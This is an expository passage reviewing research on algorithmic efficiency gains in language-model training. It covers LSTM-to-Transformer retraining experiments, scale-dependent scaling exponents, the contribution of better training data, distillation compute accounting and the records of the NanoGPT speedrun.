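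Whitfill suggests two remedies. One is to find something that changed how much compute laboratories used without affecting the quality of their methods, such as an outside shock to the supply of chips. The other is to run experiments in which researchers decide how much compute each method gets. Ho and colleagues used a partial remedy in their 2025 work on benchmarks. They estimated the benefit of compute only from families of models with the same training recipe, so that differences in methods couldn't distort the estimate.

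## Old and new language-model designs retrained side by side

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, ran the kind of experiments Whitfill recommends, using small models. They retrained old and new designs on the same text and tried to account for the statistically estimated 22,000-fold gain, one innovation at a time. Their revised paper accounts for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, down from 6,930-fold in the first version.

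The main comparison is between LSTM and Transformer networks. An LSTM processes text one word fragment at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier text in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer compares each fragment directly with all the earlier ones, and in training it can process a whole passage at once.

### Removing one part at a time

The group started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They swapped one component for an older version, retrained the model, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

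| Component | Older version | Newer version | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the normalisation step, which keeps signals in a steady range | After each block | Before each block | 1.87 |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Encoding of word order | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function, applied to each signal | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
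| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05 |

No single component gives a twofold gain. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing an innovation usually report larger gains for it than later papers that test it alongside other innovations.

### Gains that do not multiply

Four of these changes (to normalisation, the encoding of word order, the activation function and the training schedule) separate the modern Transformer from one in the style of 2017. Multiplying their separate gains predicts a 3.55-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 1.33-fold. From an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted improvement was 21.7-fold and the measured one was 7.9-fold. Both shortfalls come from the same four changes, because the step from the LSTM to the 2017-style Transformer contributes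 a factor of about 6 to both the predicted and the measured figure.

Gundlach and colleagues compare putting an old component into a modern model to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in the original Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Suppose two techniques halve the compute a model needs when used together, but neither helps alone. Removing either one doubles the compute, so each appears to give a twofold gain. Multiplying those gains gives 4, but the true gain from using both is 2.

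The choice of optimiser shows the same kind of dependence. Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, makes Transformers more efficient, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers. In Jordan's image-classifier tests, a technique's measured gain was also larger when it was removed from a finished method than when it was added to a basic one.

How far the gains depart from multiplying is less certain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs. Comparing individual runs instead gives 2.7 and 5.9, and 2.7 is closer to the predicted 3.55 than 1.33 is.

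In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Jack Sanderson and co-authors at the University of Chicago added techniques to a basic Transformer rather than removing them. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. In the smaller model, layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way of running the same calculation on a chip) gave separate gains of 1.84, 1.87 and 1.06. The product of these gains is 3.65, and the three techniques together gave 3.48. In the larger model, the product was 1.92 and the measured gain was 1.80. So gains can come close to multiplying when researchers add a few techniques to a plain baseline. The large shortfall at MIT may be due in large part to measuring each gain by removing a technique.

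### The Transformer's growing advantage

Small, constant gains could not explain a factor of 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some gains grow with compute. They trained three families of models on web text: LSTMs, 2017-style Transformers and modern Transformers, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. For each family they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, then fitted a rule for choosing the learning rate at other sizes. They took 1.9 as the lowest achievable loss and fitted a scaling law to the rest:

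| Family | Exponent $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| 2017-style Transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

The Transformers' curves are steeper, so their advantage grows with compute. To see how fast, set the reducible losses of an old and a new method equal:

$$A_{\text{old}}\,C_{\text{old}}^{-\alpha_{\text{old}}} = A_{\text{new}}\,C_{\text{new}}^{-\alpha_{\text{new}}}$$

Solving for $C_{\text{old}}$ and dividing by $C_{\text{new}}$ gives the efficiency gain, where $K$ is a constant:

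$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} = K\,C_{\text{new}}^{\,\alpha_{\text{new}}/\alpha_{\text{old}}-1}$$

The measured ratio of the new exponent to the old one is $0.093/0.067 \approx 1.39$, so the gain grows with compute $C$ as roughly $C^{0.39}$, or about 15-fold for each thousandfold rise in compute. If the ratio were 1.2, the gain would grow as $C^{0.2}$, or about fourfold over the same rise.

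The modern Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at an easy target, a loss of 5.3, and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, the gain is about 77-fold. A researcher who compared the two designs only in small experiments would have badly underestimated the Transformer's advantage at larger scales.

Other estimates for 2017 differ, partly because they use different reference methods. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimates a gain of 20 to 50 times from published translation results. The lower end compares $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP for the best earlier English–French system with $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ for the basic Transformer. The upper end uses a combination of several older models, which makes the older method appear to need more compute. The statistical study put the gain at 7 to 10 times, but its formula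 used the same multiplier for the Transformer at every scale.

### Kaplan's balance and Chinchilla's

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against the amount of training data. Under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. Under the 2022 Chinchilla law, the developer would use 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) attributes a major part of the disagreement to whether researchers count embedding parameters, the numbers a model stores for each word fragment in its vocabulary.

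Gundlach and colleagues trained no models for this comparison. They assumed that the Chinchilla law is right and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule. With their formulas, a budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, typical of the frontier in their 2023 figures, gives:

| | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla law |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 5.8 billion |
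| Word fragments of training data | 43 billion | 370 billion |
| Predicted loss | 2.22 | 2.12 |

A developer using the Chinchilla balance could reach a loss of 2.22 with $3.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, so the gain is 3.7. This gain also depends on scale. By the same formula, it is negligible at $10^{19}$ FLOP and about 7 at $10^{23}$ FLOP.

The calculation assumes that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's rule exactly, so it probably overstates the gain they made in practice. The final version of the statistical study put the gain at no more than 1.6.

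### How the total reaches 3,360

For small models, the known improvements combine to far less than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their measured gain of 7.9 by rough estimates from other papers: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into fragments. The product is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

At 2023 budgets, the reconstruction looks very different:

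| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's balance | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use a log scale because the factors multiply, so their logarithms add. On that scale, two changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain.

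But those two changes are not fully separate. The "Transformer with Kaplan's balance" is the 2017-style Transformer with the calculated penalty for poor balance. That penalty reduces the gain in the first row by a factor of 3.7, and removing it produces the gain in the second. The two gains multiply to about 1,300, which is the advantage of a well-balanced 2017-style Transformer over an LSTM. Nearly nine-tenths of the reconstruction therefore depends on one measured difference in slope.

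The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to possible errors in the exponents, better data, better text splitting and many small innovations they didn't test. The yearly rates differ by more than the totals suggest, because the factor of 22,000 covers nine years, while the factor of 3,360 covers eleven, at 2.1-fold a year.

### One series of models, two rates of progress

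If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues used a series of mixture-of-experts models to show this. These models contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each word fragment, while a dense model, such as a plain Transformer, uses all its parameters for every fragment.

The gain over LSTMs grows roughly as $C^{0.39}$, where $C$ is compute, so a 3.5-fold yearly rise in compute is enough to make the gain grow by 63 per cent a year. If compute budgets stopped growing, that growth rate would fall to zero, the same as the rate against dense Transformers.

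The paper's figures therefore give several rates for what people usually describe as one trend:

| Comparison | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|
| Methods of 2012 and 2023, with budgets growing as they did | 2.1-fold |
| A decade of progress with compute fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP | about 1.35-fold |
| One unchanged design with growing budgets, against LSTMs | 1.63-fold |
| The same design and budgets, against dense Transformers | none |

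The second row is calculated from a total gain of about 20-fold over ten years, which is slower than Moore's law. Developers of small models may therefore have gained more from better chips than from better methods, while developers at the frontier gained far more from methods.

A yearly rate of efficiency improvement has a definite meaning only if we specify a reference method and how compute changes over time. "Efficiency improves threefold a year" could describe a stream of new inventions, or one old invention that yields larger gains as training compute grows. These have very different implications for what would happen if compute stopped growing. Most of the statistical estimates can't distinguish between them. For example, Ho and colleagues assumed in their benchmark study that gains were the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test that assumption.

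The starting date also affects the yearly rate when most of the gain comes from one switch. The first version of the paper extended the reconstruction to 2025 and found a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, for which Epoch AI gives a rate of 2.23-fold a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts the years from 2017 and gets a halving time of about seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. With compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOP, Forethought's halving time is about 13 months, and the switch from LSTMs to Transformers still accounts for almost all of that progress.

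The zero in the table works as an illustration but is probably wrong for mixture-of-experts models. Gundlach and colleagues took the constant factor of 2 from the literature and said its dependence on scale was uncertain. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at Ant Group and found that the advantage over dense models rises with compute as a power law. They predicted a more than sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP for a model that uses about 3 per cent of its sub-networks at a time. They then trained such a model, with 0.85 billion parameters active at once, and it matched a dense model with 6.1 billion. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, also found that the gap widens with scale. If these findings are right, the same series would show some progress even against dense Transformers,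 and scale-dependent changes would account for more than 88 per cent of the total.

### Small runs and a long extrapolation

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the 3,360-fold total. The LSTM runs stopped at roughly $10^{17}$ FLOP, and the 2023 budget is about 100,000 times larger. In the review for Epoch AI, Ho calls this kind of step "heroically extrapolating" and notes that the scale dependence could itself change with scale.

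The margin on each fitted exponent is at most 0.001, but it covers only the scatter around each curve. Gundlach and colleagues also varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent either way. When they kept the LSTM's measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Holding the other fitted constant fixed instead gave 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but this is a less fair test because it also changes the predicted losses within the range they had measured. Even the narrower range extends far below the 22,000-fold estimate, so although the reconstruction is good evidence that scale could explain a large gain, it is not a reliable estimate of the gain's size.

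Differences in exponent that the paper treats as negligible can matter over such a wide range of compute. If the two Transformer exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, were exact, the modern design's advantage would double between $10^{15}$ FLOP and the 2023 budget.

The comparison also depends on how well the LSTM represents the older methods. The group used one layer and took most of the settings from a strong 2017 study. In their tests, two layers did worse, and dropout, a common technique for LSTMs, raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5. But the LSTM's training signal passed back through only 32 word fragments, while the Transformer could learn from passages of 128. They found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and they acknowledge that thorough tuning at every size might narrow the gap or change the slope.

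A newer relative of the LSTM scales much better. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using between $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ and $8.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The xLSTM, which also reads text in sequence but has a redesigned memory, reached a lower loss than a Transformer at every compute budget. With 22 word fragments of training text per parameter, the exponents were 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer. They fitted the whole loss, without a floor, so these exponents aren't comparable with 0.067 and 0.093. The result doesn't contradict the MIT finding about the older LSTM, but it suggests that the poor slope came from that LSTM's particular design or settings rather than from reading text in sequence.

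Research on optimisers shows that tuning can affect whether a gain appears to depend on scale. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the best new optimisers' speed-up over AdamW fell from 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) finds that such gains hold steady across sizes if researchers adjust the settings correctly as models grow. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a steady 40 per cent gain for Muon, one of these optimisers. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar effect of tuning with SGD. With large batches they could hardly scale a Transformer at all, but with the settings from a later study, the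 gap to AdamW was a modest factor of 1.67 and barely changed with scale.

The reconstruction also stops in 2023, before developers began training models at scale to reason at length before answering. Forethought thinks it rather likely that the reinforcement learning behind such models is scale-dependent, because training can reward success only if the model sometimes succeeds, but it found no conclusive evidence. However, Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved in the year before its February 2026 review without much growth in training compute, so an advantage that grows with compute can't explain that improvement.

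### Do better methods change the exponent?

Most earlier work suggested that changing a model's design or optimizer has little effect on the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues that found no difference in exponents between LSTMs and another recurrent network, or between Adam and SGD. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found little difference between several translation designs, including one that combined LSTM and Transformer parts. Both studies measured how error falls with more data, while the MIT experiments measured how it falls with more compute, so the results are compatible.

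Some earlier evidence supports the MIT result. The closest independent support is Droppo and Elibol's 2021 finding that Transformers have a steeper scaling curve than LSTMs in speech models. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists a 2023 comparison of ten language-model designs in which the ranking changed with scale.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, so changes to the design or data affect only the constants. One of these mechanisms is an averaging effect across a Transformer's layers, so an LSTM may have different exponents. Their view fits the MIT results fairly well, since the two Transformers have nearly equal exponents and the LSTM's differs. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) disagree about optimisers. They found an exponent of about 0.31 with one optimiser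 and 0.12 with another in a simplified mathematical model, but it is not yet known whether this carries over to large language models.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* divides innovations into compute-dependent ones, whose benefits appear mainly at scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. Its experiments support the first category better than the second:

| Technique | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
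|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two attention techniques, which save memory or computation by simplifying how fragments are compared, made the small model less efficient than the baseline, while the larger model almost matched it. That fits a benefit that needs scale, although neither technique had produced a gain by 110 million parameters. The supposedly compute-independent techniques lost much of their benefit when the model roughly doubled in size. Only two sizes were tested, both far smaller than frontier models, so it is unclear whether those gains would level off or disappear.

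Even if the Transformer's steeper curve is real, it may reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that efficiency gains depend on scale but suggests that researchers found methods suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them, and might have found more methods that work well in small runs. The low rate of progress at $10^{16}$ FLOP would then be a poor guide to how fast methods would improve if compute stopped growing.

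## How much of the gain comes from better training data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so they had to take their estimate of the gain from better data, roughly a factor of 3, from other papers. In September 2026, two researchers measured the effect of data directly, using open models and public text collections. One of these collections, OpenWebText from 2019, has about 9 billion word fragments from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, is far larger and was filtered with much more sophisticated methods.

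### Seven recipes and seven text collections

The pair chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the model's design, optimiser and training settings, and the seven recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The pair trained combinations of recipes and collections with budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP and scored the models on OLMES, ten sets of fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions.

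They couldn't compare the models by loss, because the models were trained on different text. As *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) explains, easier text gives a lower loss whatever its quality. Measuring every model's loss on the same separate text would avoid this problem but favour whichever training collection most resembled that text. Question scores are noisier, so they repeated most runs with different random starting points.

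| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total efficiency gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

The separate totals for data and recipe are for a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP. The joint total of about 15 comes from compounding 1.57 a year over six years, and is about a third of 44, the product of the two separate gains. Random error probably doesn't explain the gap, since even the top of the joint estimate's error range, 1.65 a year, compounds to only 20.

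The pair nonetheless concluded that the two gains hardly interact. At a budget of $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, they could explain 88 per cent of the variation in scores by assigning each recipe and each collection a fixed number of points and adding the two. Both results can be true, because the effects on scores can add even when the efficiency gains don't multiply.

Suppose better data adds 4 points at any compute budget and a better recipe adds 2, so together they add 6. Suppose also that each of the first four halvings of compute lowers the score by 1 point, and each later halving lowers it by 2. Better data alone then offsets four halvings, a 16-fold efficiency gain, and the better recipe alone offsets two, a 4-fold gain. Together they offset five halvings, so the joint gain is 32-fold, not the 64-fold gain that multiplying the separate gains would give.

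The recipe may also add fewer points at small budgets, which a test at one budget can't show. The remaining 12 per cent of the variation could include real interaction, since the pair trained each of the 49 combinations only once at that budget.

The separate gains from data and recipes don't multiply together, so the share credited to each depends on which changes first. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 starting point, switching to the new data first gives a 12-fold gain, which the new recipe then multiplies by only 1.25. Switching recipes first gives a 3.7-fold gain, which the new data then multiply by about 4. On a log scale, data account for 92 per cent of the joint gain in the first case and 52 per cent in the second. Data therefore contributed at least half of the gain on these tests, but the pair's figure of 3.24 times as much from data as from recipes is less meaningful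 than it appears.

### What small runs leave out

The joint rate of 1.57-fold a year is about half the threefold rate from the statistical study of language models. One reason the pair gives is that many improvements to recipes matter mainly in large runs. These improvements keep training stable across thousands of chips or make long passages practical to process, and neither benefit could show up in small models that read 2,048 fragments at a time. The pair thinks better recipes may have contributed mainly by making it possible to train with much more compute. The pair also tuned the settings only lightly, so the gain from recipes is less certain than its error range suggests.

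The measured gain also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse on the ten question sets than models trained on the older OpenWebText. A coding test might well have reversed that order.

Small models probably gain the most from clean text because they have little capacity to spare, and research on filtering supports this. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) fixed the training recipe at each scale and varied only the text, which they selected from a pool of 240 trillion word fragments. The best filter they tried was a simple classifier that kept the 10% of documents most similar to a set of example instructions and popular Reddit explanations. Their best model, which had 7 billion parameters, scored about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B on 53 tasks but used 6.6 times less training compute.

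That factor probably overstates the gain from data. The two models had different recipes, and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion fragments, more than 90 times what the Chinchilla law recommends for its size. Training a small model this long takes extra compute, but developers do it because a small model needs less compute to run. Li and colleagues also trained their model well past the recommended amount, but not nearly as far.

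Small runs are fairly good at showing which of two collections is better. Ten filtering methods' scores on 400-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with their scores in runs that used nearly 300 times as much compute. The research institute Ai2 ranked 25 collections using OLMES and found that results on two benchmarks, MMLU and ARC-Easy, were highly predictable from runs with about one ten-thousandth of the compute.

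The size of the gain is harder to predict. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports on more than 500 models trained with up to about $10^{22}$ FLOP. The best share of text to keep rose from the top 3 per cent at $10^{20}$ FLOP to a predicted 30 per cent at $10^{23}$. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on unfiltered web text. With a pool of 670 million fragments, models of at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the whole pool than on any of five filtered versions. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

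Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the full pool of 240 trillion fragments, training on unfiltered text could start to work better than training on one standard filtered version at about $10^{30}$ FLOP. Ten million H100 chips at full speed would take about three years to do that much computation, so filtering will remain useful for a long time. But its advantage seems to shrink with scale, whereas the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows.

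The 12-fold gain from data would not necessarily be smaller at the frontier, because newer collections are also much larger. At the Chinchilla ratio, a run of $10^{19}$ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run with 100 times the compute needs ten times as much text, so a developer using OpenWebText would have to repeat it several times. The benefit of cleaner text may therefore fall with scale while the benefit of more text rises, and nobody has measured the net effect.

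### Is most algorithmic progress data progress?

The experiment is close to one that Beren Millidge had proposed in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025). Millidge argued that much of what analysts call "algorithmic progress" comes from better data. One example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that is far more capable than Meta's older Llama 2 despite an almost identical design and training setup. Qwen3 was trained on a larger dataset with a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering text, which is much closer to what benchmarks test.

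Millidge compared gains from better training data to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, and to a child whose whole upbringing has been preparation for an exam. Spending on data fits the argument, since Millidge put the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, at around $1 billion each. But Millidge acknowledged that the argument rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence, and suggested testing it by training models with old and new recipes on old and new data.

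The 2026 experiment supports the direction of Millidge's claim but tests a narrower one. Most of its collections were selected from the same web crawl, while Millidge was writing mainly about synthetic and expert-written text aimed at particular skills. That text could contribute more than a 12-fold gain, or it could improve only the skills it targets.

There is good evidence that the efficiency gain from better training data depends on how closely the data matches the tests used to measure it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* selected web text that resembled the practice questions of ten benchmarks. The average efficiency gain on those benchmarks, compared with unfiltered text, was 4.7. In one of the paper's two text pools, the gain ranged from 1.8 on WinoGrande, a test of everyday language understanding, to 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions.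 But on 39 other benchmarks, the resulting model scored 44.2, below the 46.3 of a model trained on the filtered text from *DataComp-LM*.

The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues can't settle how much of the gain comes from better training data. It left part of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, and some readers took that part as the most that data could have contributed. One of its co-authors replied, in a discussion of Millidge's essay, that the gains are calculated from loss, which has no simple relationship to performance on real tasks.

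### What goes under the word "algorithmic"

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides the improvements that people lump together into five categories:

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Mixture-of-experts models, optimisers | Probably under 10-fold since 2018, beyond the Transformer itself |
| Longer context | Attention that needs less memory | Very important, but hard to quantify |
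| Optimisation for particular hardware | Number formats, parallel running | Large at first, then limited by a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written and synthetic text, filtering | Important, but hard to quantify |
| Changes in what models can do | Training on human feedback, long reasoning, images | Not really a matter of efficiency |

The third category is easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of its computing capacity that it uses falls from 60 to 40 per cent. Its engineers then bring it back to 60, and may call this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. But an analyst who counted the new chips as growth in compute, assuming 60 per cent use, has already included that gain and can't also multiply by 1.5.

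Byrnes applied the categories to nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so that GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes guessed that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, the learning method 5, optimisation 2.5 and better data 8. The factor for data is not far from the 12-fold gain in the later experiment, but it is weak evidence for that result because Byrnes has no experience of training language models and chose the factors to multiply to 600.

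One reader objected to the boundaries between the categories. A small model trained on human feedback and long reasoning can match a larger one trained without them, which is an efficiency gain by the usual definition. Synthetic text is also hard to classify, because a better algorithm may have produced it. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from games it played against itself, so its improvement could count as progress in either data or methods.

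### The larger model's compute

Synthetic text also raises an accounting problem, because another model uses compute to write it. The same problem arises in distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", as DistilBERT did from BERT. Epoch AI notes that analysts typically count only the student's training compute.

DistilBERT's efficiency gain depends on how much of BERT's training compute an analyst adds to its own. These figures treat the two models as equally capable:

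| Share of BERT's training compute charged to DistilBERT | Total cost as a share of BERT's | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 33 |
| A tenth, if ten students share one teacher | 13% | 7.7 |
| All of it | 103% | 0.97 |

The first row suits a company that already has the teacher and wants a cheap copy. The last row suits someone asking how much compute it takes to reach that capability from scratch. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) similarly finds in experiments that distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a limit on compute or data that depends on the student's size.

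The compute needed to produce synthetic text varies. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), generating text and training on it took 5.0 times as much compute as training on repeated original text for a model with 400 million parameters, and 2.6 times as much for one with 1.1 billion. An analyst who counted only the final training run would miss the compute used to prepare the generator and produce the text, which was 27 per cent of the total for the smaller model and 19 per cent for the larger. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that well-designed rephrasing of existing documents doesn't need massive compute, but that naive methods can use a lot of it and bring little benefit.

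European regulators count more of this compute than efficiency studies usually do. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, a distilled model's total includes the compute used for the original model (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025) and for generating synthetic data (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, 2025). Under these rules, much of the apparent efficiency gain from distillation would disappear.

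Distillation also mainly speeds up catch-up progress. Epoch AI points out that a developer whose largest run used $10^{25}$ FLOP can distil that model into one that needs less compute, but can't use distillation to reach a higher capability with the same $10^{25}$ FLOP. Byrnes expects students to keep improving as their teachers do, so the compute attributed to models at a given capability level could keep falling even if nobody improved the distillation method. Distillation can't explain all of the measured progress, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data also found very fast rates.

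### A rate that combines methods and data

When a study doesn't separate methods from data, its efficiency rate is a rate of software progress. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls for a developer who has both the newest methods and the newest text. A hospital that trains a model only on its own records would benefit from the methods but not from a better selection of web pages. If the rate comes from general-knowledge questions, it may also be a poor guide to progress in coding, even for a developer who has both.

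The two parts may not last equally long either. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that past improvements in data quality mostly came from finding or buying good work that people could already produce. Once training data are as good as the best human work, developers will have to create something better, which is probably harder. Forethought expects this to slow progress once, without stopping it. It says the effect may be small, because data in many areas are already close to that level and progress there may not have slowed.

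## Speed contests on fixed hardware

In a speed contest, the organisers fix the hardware, the text and the target, and anyone can submit a faster method. The experiments on designs and data, by contrast, compared methods researchers chose beforehand.

Keller Jordan's NanoGPT speedrun is a contest of this kind for language models. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a model until its loss on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, falls to 3.28. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of about 4 per cent. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's copy of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. The copy took 45 minutes to train.

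According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, the project's public code page, contestants can change the model's design, the optimiser and the code, but not the stream of training or test text. Results vary from run to run, so contestants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1 per cent, that the average loss meets the target. Jordan waived this requirement for changes that only make the code faster. One contestant's tests later suggested that four records accepted under the waiver had an average loss of 3.281, just above the target. Jordan let the records stand because the likely cause was a change Jordan had made.

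These are some of the records. Those up to October 2025 come from the project's table, and the last two come from *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026).

| Date | Old record | New record | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | – | 45 min | Karpathy's starting version |
| 4 October 2024 | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | Muon, a new optimiser |
| 14 October 2024 | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | New activation function, extra normalisation, better initial values |
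| 19 November 2024 | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | Code that makes long passages cheaper to process |
| 24 October 2025 | 2.36 min | 2.35 min | NorMuon, a refinement of Muon |
| By October 2026 | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | Large table of short phrases, cheaper early training, fewer layers |
| 28 October 2026 | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | Hints looked up in a much larger collection of text |

### Did progress slow down?

From the first version to Brunborg's run, training became about 400 times faster in 29 months, or about 12 times faster each year. In August 2025, the midpoint of that period, the record was 169 seconds.

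| Period | Total speed-up | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 16 | 10 |
| Second half | 25 | 14 |
| Second half without the last record | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Second half without the last two records | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the first half's gain came in its first eight months, most of it between October and December 2024. Progress slowed sharply after January 2025, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) describes the record staying near three minutes until July. Two records then more than made up for the slowdown.

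The early rate is a poor measure of how fast people invent new techniques, because the contest started from an old design and contestants spent the first months applying several years of published research. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the 77 records set by March 2026 by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7 to the 31-fold speed-up at that point, adapted techniques contributed 3.0, and new inventions 1.6. Of the first 20 records, only the Muon record came from a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

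After that, the typical gain per record stayed at about 1 or 2 per cent. Neither the early burst nor the steady period would have led a forecaster to expect a sixfold improvement from one change in October 2026.

### Less text and faster code

A training run can get shorter because the model learns more from the same amount of text or because the chips process text faster. The project's published figures allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed. The November 2024 version of its page, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7*, lists 3,242 training steps, compared with 19,560 for Karpathy's version, with about the same amount of text in each step.

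| Version | Time | Training text (billion fragments) | Minutes per billion fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | 10 | 4.5 |
| November 2024 | 7.8 min | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| October 2025 | 2.35 min | 0.73 | 3.2 |

In the first six months, the whole gain came from needing less text. Contestants had also made the code faster, but their new designs presumably added about as much work per fragment of text as the faster code saved. By October 2025 the total speed-up was 19-fold, with a factor of 14 from using less text and 1.4 from processing it faster. Some of that 1.4 came from removing parts of the network rather than from better code.

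Muon can speed up training even though it does extra work in each step. An optimiser's update to a layer is a matrix that can be written as $G = USV^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ hold directions and $S$ holds the strength of the update in each direction. Muon replaces $G$ with approximately $UV^{\top}$, so every direction gets about the same strength. Computing $UV^{\top}$ exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication. *Modded-NanoGPT* reports that models trained with Muon learn about 1.5 times as much from the same text, and that Muon adds less than 2 per cent to the running time.

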